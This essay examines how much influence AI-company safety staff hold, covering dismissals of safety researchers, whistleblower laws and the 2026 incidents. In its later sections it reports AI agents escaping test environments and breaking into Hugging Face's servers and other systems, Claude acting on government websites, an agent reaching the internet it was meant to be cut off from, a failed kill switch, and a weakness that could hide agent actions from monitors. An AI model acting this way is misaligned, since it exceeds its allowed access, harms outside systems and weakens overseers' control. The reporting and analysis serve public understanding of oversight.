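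Still, the request addresses the main obstacle safety staff face. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said nobody was willing to stop alone. In the invented example, a delay costs the booming company $40 million. Suppose $30 million of that is business lost to rivals. If every company had to delay together, the cost would fall to $10 million, and staff with only a 0.1 chance of leaving, whose threat is worth $20 million, would win the argument. An enforceable agreement between companies could help safety staff more than a large rise in their bargaining power.

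Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of growing concern among staff and others. The companies were also responding to their own models' attacks on outside systems, which they would have had to investigate even without a letter. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

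### When the company ends the argument

Threatening to leave is risky if executives would rather lose the employee. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also criticised the company in an email to an internal group. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

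More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust it had caused, and in February 2021 Google promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures. That month it also dismissed her team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru's departure drew far more readers to her paper, but the team lost both its leaders within three months.

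In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account, in which he had written a memo about OpenAI's security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the old board resign. Aschenbrenner also said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security warnings had led to his dismissal.

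### Wang, Korbak and Balesni

A similar dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

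The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. They denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that Astra's design might make it harder to monitor, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
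- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to inspection. The letter described him as having the support of directors and executives, consulting his managers, and removing sensitive details before he shared anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she wrote, and had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

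OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it did not dismiss employees for raising concerns and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI did not say which policies the researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled.

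Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI also suspected the three of passing details of model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about secrets, because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals for allegedly bugging an executives' meeting room.

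Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that at least some of them shared material with outside researchers as part of their work. They disagree about whether any of it was confidential and whether the three's criticism influenced their dismissal. Disappearing messages don't settle either point, because security-minded people use such messages routinely, but the messages also remove evidence of leaks. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to pace AI, but many colleagues who kept their jobs had done the same.

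An employee can break a rule and still be fired mainly for being a nuisance. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who handled similar information in the same way but didn't criticise the company. Retaliation would look likely if OpenAI only warned them, while its account would be much stronger if it dismissed them too. No outside body has published such a comparison.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked for some of this evidence on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised concerns or talked to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Members of Congress who send such letters on their own cannot force a company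 to answer.

The lawmakers also described an earlier complaint that had failed. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees used the channel that companies usually recommend and warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *The New York Times*, which the lawmakers cited, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

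Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, its silence about the details leaves safety staff unable to tell which conversations with outside evaluators are safe, so cautious people will have fewer of them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end or restrict METR's work. That has not happened so far, and METR was one of the four groups that began assessments inside the company in November.

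### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws matter most to employees who cannot afford to leave. Someone with valuable unvested shares could report a danger to an official and, if the law works, keep her job and her shares. These laws are therefore more valuable in a boom, when leaving costs employees the most.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
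| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, substantial dangers to the public | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, managers | A bill introduced in May 2025, not yet law |
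| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Has covered AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report such risks internally. Winshell (2025) objected in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed whom the law protects and weakened its safeguards. Coxon, who trained models, probably would not have qualified for protection, though Robinson probably would have.

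"Illusion" is too harsh, though, because an older California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, whatever her job. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An engineer who learned that her company had skipped a test its framework required could therefore report it as a breach of the law, whereas before 2026 the company would often have broken only a promise.

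SB 53 would not have protected Korbak or Balesni for talking to METR or Redwood Research, even about a catastrophic danger, because neither organization is a public authority or part of OpenAI. It might have protected them for sending the same information to the attorney general. But a safety researcher who is unsure how serious a problem is will often want an outside expert's opinion before making an official report.

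The federal bill would reach further than SB 53 because it covers contractors and does not depend on job title. Employees could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could make them give up these rights. Like SB 53, the bill would not clearly protect conversations with outside researchers. Senators and representatives of both parties introduced it, but it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

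Under European rules, if an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered for it, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. If the OpenAI dispute had happened in Europe and the researchers had first made such a report, OpenAI would have had to explain itself to a court. The EU's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Its officials can use information from anywhere, but a researcher employed in San Francisco could not count on a European court to give her job back.

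### Staying or leaving

The case for staying is strongest for people who control something the company needs. An evaluator who must sign off on a launch can change a decision this month, and if she leaves, executives will choose her successor. Staff inside also see problems that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. The things Salib lists Leike as having given up are also reasons why a worried researcher should stay.

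Those reasons are weaker when nobody acts on what the researcher finds. OpenAI's executives heard the warning about monitoring and did not change the schedule, and the Superalignment team spent months asking for chips it never received. People in that position add to the company's reputation for safety without making it safer. Leaving ends that benefit to the company, and moving to a more careful developer lets them keep using their skills, though it may also make the race between the two companies closer.

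A resignation on its own has seldom changed a decision about a model. In the successful cases, the company faced additional pressure. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft had jobs ready for them. Kokotajlo's departure helped expose specific contract terms that OpenAI could not easily defend, and the former employees of 2025 appealed to officials whose approval OpenAI needed. Coxon and Robinson drew attention with general warnings but made no specific demand that executives could meet. Both may have influenced colleagues or legislators in ways that will take longer to appear.

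How company fortunes affect this choice depends mainly on how much staff are asking for. Prosperous companies have given up contract terms and contracts that were worth little to them, and a staff protest may be enough to win such concessions. A delay that lets a rival get ahead would hurt a company much more, and no individual resignation is known to have secured one.

An employee can protect herself against Hirschman's trap by choosing in advance which company decision would make her leave, and telling her manager. Executives then have a reason to listen while she is still there, because whether she leaves depends on what the company does. The threat works only if she means it, which is easier before the next block of shares is due to vest.

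## What the safety incidents of 2026 changed, and for how long

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The agents had also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Both companies were booming and preparing to sell shares to the public, so the months that followed are a test of whether accidents give safety staff influence regardless of a company's finances.

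| Date in 2026 | Safety measures | Training and releases |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI starts training a stronger model |
| Early September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
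| 9 October | Anthropic reports suspending live internet access in internal evaluations | |
| 5 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber |
| 9 November | OpenAI introduces a system for stopping AI jobs | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI publishes new rules (18 November) | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### A request that executives refused before the breach

The clearest change at OpenAI is that it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Executives had reportedly dismissed two employees' warning about monitoring months before the breach. In August OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI was rich and in a hurry both before and after July, so the breach is by far the most likely reason for the change.

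The concession was significant because OpenAI's monitoring will add about 20% in computing overhead for as long as the rule lasts.

The two employees may not have gained influence, because executives would probably have ordered more monitoring after such an incident even if nobody had asked for it before. But people who understood monitoring became harder to do without, as Hickson's theory of departmental power would predict, and OpenAI gave them some authority. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

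The rule reverses the burden of proof that kept engineers from getting the pictures they requested of the space shuttle Columbia's wing. Its weakness is that researchers who want the run to continue help decide whether the alarm is false.

Warnings also have to reach the people who can act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about all of it or understand what it meant. Safety staff with the right to stop the tests could not have used that right on 5 July without the information their colleagues already had.

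### Whether a rule or an accident slowed Astra

OpenAI slowed down in August for two separate reasons. The first was the breach, after which it immediately stopped some runs, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The second was that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, as it announced on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

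Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI's first Preparedness team presumably wrote much of it, and the company moved the team's head to other work in 2024. If the team did write the rule, safety staff helped to slow a flagship product in 2026 through a rule that outlasted their positions. This is some of the best evidence from any AI company that formal powers can survive a boom.

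The breach probably made the rule easier to apply. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, and at a calmer time executives could have asked for firmer evidence before accepting a delay. Forlini reported that OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that can't be true of its decision to stop runs immediately after the incident.

OpenAI has not said who proposed the slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented it to reporters, and he had already signed the July statement by AI company employees supporting tools for pacing AI development. A research leader who wanted to slow down may have mattered more than anything the safety teams said. OpenAI also faced outside pressure, including a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders (TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026)). The computing shortage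 OpenAI reported in September is a weaker explanation, because it came largely from customers' heavy use of Astra after the release.

Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure was less than four hours of the company's revenue that August. The delay to Astra could have cost far more. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model on 7 August, and if it raised revenue by 10%, the four-week wait would have cost about $300 million. That is a large sum to give up because of a risk test, though OpenAI could still expect to earn most of Astra's revenue after the release.

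For at least a few weeks, safety researchers also had first claim on a scarce resource, a priority that the Superalignment team never had. OpenAI required much of its research to move to more secure computing environments before it could resume, and it put safety and alignment work at the front of the queue.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI. He left in 2021, founded a research group on AI alignment and later worked for the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can veto releases.

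In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve so quickly that people permanently lost control of it. He subjectively estimated the risk of catastrophe at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

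Christiano's appointment gave safety staff a director who could follow a technical objection without having it explained first, but it delayed no product and gave employees no new rights. He attends the company's own board only as a non-voting observer, so he does not share responsibility for its profits as most of the Foundation's directors do. It is unclear whether a worried evaluator could get a meeting with him.

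It is not known who suggested the new director. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days before the announcement, but arranging a board seat presumably takes longer than that, so the July breach is a more likely cause. The company may also have wanted someone well known for his safety concerns on the safety committee to reassure regulators and investors before a share offering, even if the directors wanted his advice too.

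Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee does badly by that standard. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the year's incidents when Christiano joined, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and the committee has not publicly reported blocking a launch since then.

### A smaller breach and a wider pause

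On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot service, although the company had meant to keep the agent offline. OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

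In August, OpenAI stopped only part of its training after a serious attack on another company. In September, it stopped much more after an incident that seems to have done far less damage. Executives had evidently become more willing to stop training, as the accident-based view predicts for the first months after a scare.

It helped that OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured written argument that the run could go ahead safely. The argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that proved false, an evaluator could point out that the grounds for continuing had gone, without having to show that the agent was dangerous. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed requiring structured documentation for every frontier run of this kind. In the proposal, it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it could not yet make them as rigorous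 as those in aviation.

OpenAI also had to rebuild its kill switch for models after the existing one failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training without internet access on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had checked. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart, and the evaluators could not delay training until they had seen the flaws repaired.

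Politics may have made the pause longer or wider. Three days after the September incident, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies should not train models without a strong case that people would keep control of them. Continuing to train models right after making these statements would have been awkward.

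The launch that OpenAI shelved around the end of that month is a better sign of staff influence. Moveable Feed's newsletter *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that internal researchers had raised during testing. The account is second-hand, and the researchers may not have been safety staff. But if the account is right, people inside the company stopped a release during a boom by reporting what they had found.

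Individual safety staff did not all benefit from the new caution. OpenAI's dismissal of three of them became public on the day training resumed.

### Anthropic restricts its own tests

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

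Running the tests offline was a much smaller commercial sacrifice than delaying a model. Most of the burden fell on the evaluators, who now have to judge Claude's online behavior from offline tests and may miss problems that appear only on real sites. The measure protected outsiders from the tests but gave the testers no visible say over products.

Anthropic did not name the person who proposed the suspension. Whoever proposed it, the company had good reasons to act, since it was already in court with the federal government and about six weeks from listing its shares. Calling the measure a suspension also left the company free to restore access. It is unclear whether it had done so by early December.

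### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by the public, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, frontier models train without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has got online, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For other problems, someone can order a halt, which should stop the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on 9 November (OpenAI's *Safety*).

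An automatic stop doesn't depend on a junior employee's courage or on whether she has shares about to vest. But it works only for dangers that the monitors can recognise, and reaching the internet is unusually easy to define. Nobody could write an equally simple trigger for a model that is misleading its developers, so safety staff still have to persuade someone to act on dangers of that kind.

Who can restart a halted job may matter more than the 35 seconds. NASA's Marshall centre had a launch constraint in place but lifted it for one flight after another. If the head of a research project can restart the job, the new power to stop it may achieve only a short pause. If restarting requires the agreement of someone with no stake in the schedule, safety staff have gained something close to a veto. Similarly, if executives can overrule the reviews between stages, as they can overrule the Safety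 Advisory Group, the reviews will cause delay without giving safety staff much more authority.

In late November OpenAI presented these measures as its current practice, so its ban on internet access during frontier training had lasted nearly two months. The engineering work and monitoring that the measures required had not stopped the company from releasing models.

### Pauses and the release schedule

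OpenAI began training the model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra only ten days after announcing that its largest planned run was on hold. The two decisions may have been consistent, since the run on hold was for reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a longer stage in which a model learns from text. But the new training shows how little OpenAI's ambitions had changed. Together the two pauses covered about 25 days, or a fifth of the time from the July disclosure to the end of November, and neither stopped all of the company's research.

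It is hard to tell from the releases whether the safety staff had a lasting influence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, three months after worries about hacking had slowed Astra. This could mean that the safety staff gained a few weeks' delay but failed to persuade the company. However, a company with better safeguards might reasonably release as many models as before. Some of the November models might also have come out sooner, or with fewer protections, if the breach had never happened, though nobody outside the companies knows the original schedule.

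Competition is the most likely reason executives would tire of pausing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and OpenAI released a rival model within about a week. Siddiqui reported that Altman had raised the possibility of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a more formal plan. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one, starting with how well people could monitor the model. The plan did not specify a threshold or explain how a company would pass the checks.

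OpenAI supported the proposal by pointing out that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Agreed rules would reduce that disadvantage, but a company could also use the argument as an excuse, saying later that it would have paused if the others had agreed. OpenAI has promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support", but a company can leave a voluntary standard whenever it chooses.

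### Telling a lasting change from a temporary one

Every measure since July has followed a recent incident, and the next incident came before anyone could relax. Safety staff have therefore not yet had to defend the new rules in a quiet year, when executives could reasonably ask why they still pay for so much monitoring.

An observer can learn little in four months about whether safety staff have gained lasting influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose executives grant every justified request for a delay just after an accident, and the chance that they will grant one then halves each year. After four months the chance is still 79%. Executives would grant five requests in a row about 31% of the time, so five successes would barely distinguish fading influence from permanent influence. After two years the chance is 25%, and executives would grant five in a row only about once in a thousand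 times, so an observer who saw five successes then could be fairly sure that some of the influence had lasted.

The wait may be longer in practice. NASA moved its new technical authority back into the centres' engineering departments about three years after the Columbia accident, and Congress loosened its rule on bank risk committees nearly eight years after passing it.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August could provide some evidence sooner. The old version obliged the company to slow Astra. If the new one raises the threshold or lets executives decide whether to slow down, safety staff will have lost a power that worked the first time anyone needed it. If it includes the November rules, they will become harder to ignore, because California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, while a blog post creates no such clear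 duty. OpenAI could still rewrite the framework again, but it would have to do so openly.

The 20% monitoring overhead is another useful indicator, provided OpenAI keeps publishing it. It could fall because the monitors become more efficient or because the company monitors fewer runs, so outsiders would also need to know how many runs are monitored. The most useful indicator would be a record of halted jobs showing who ordered each halt, who allowed the restart and how long the job was stopped. If safety staff halted a few jobs on their own judgement, in a month with no scandal and against the research team's wishes, that would be better evidence of their influence than either of the pauses that made the news.
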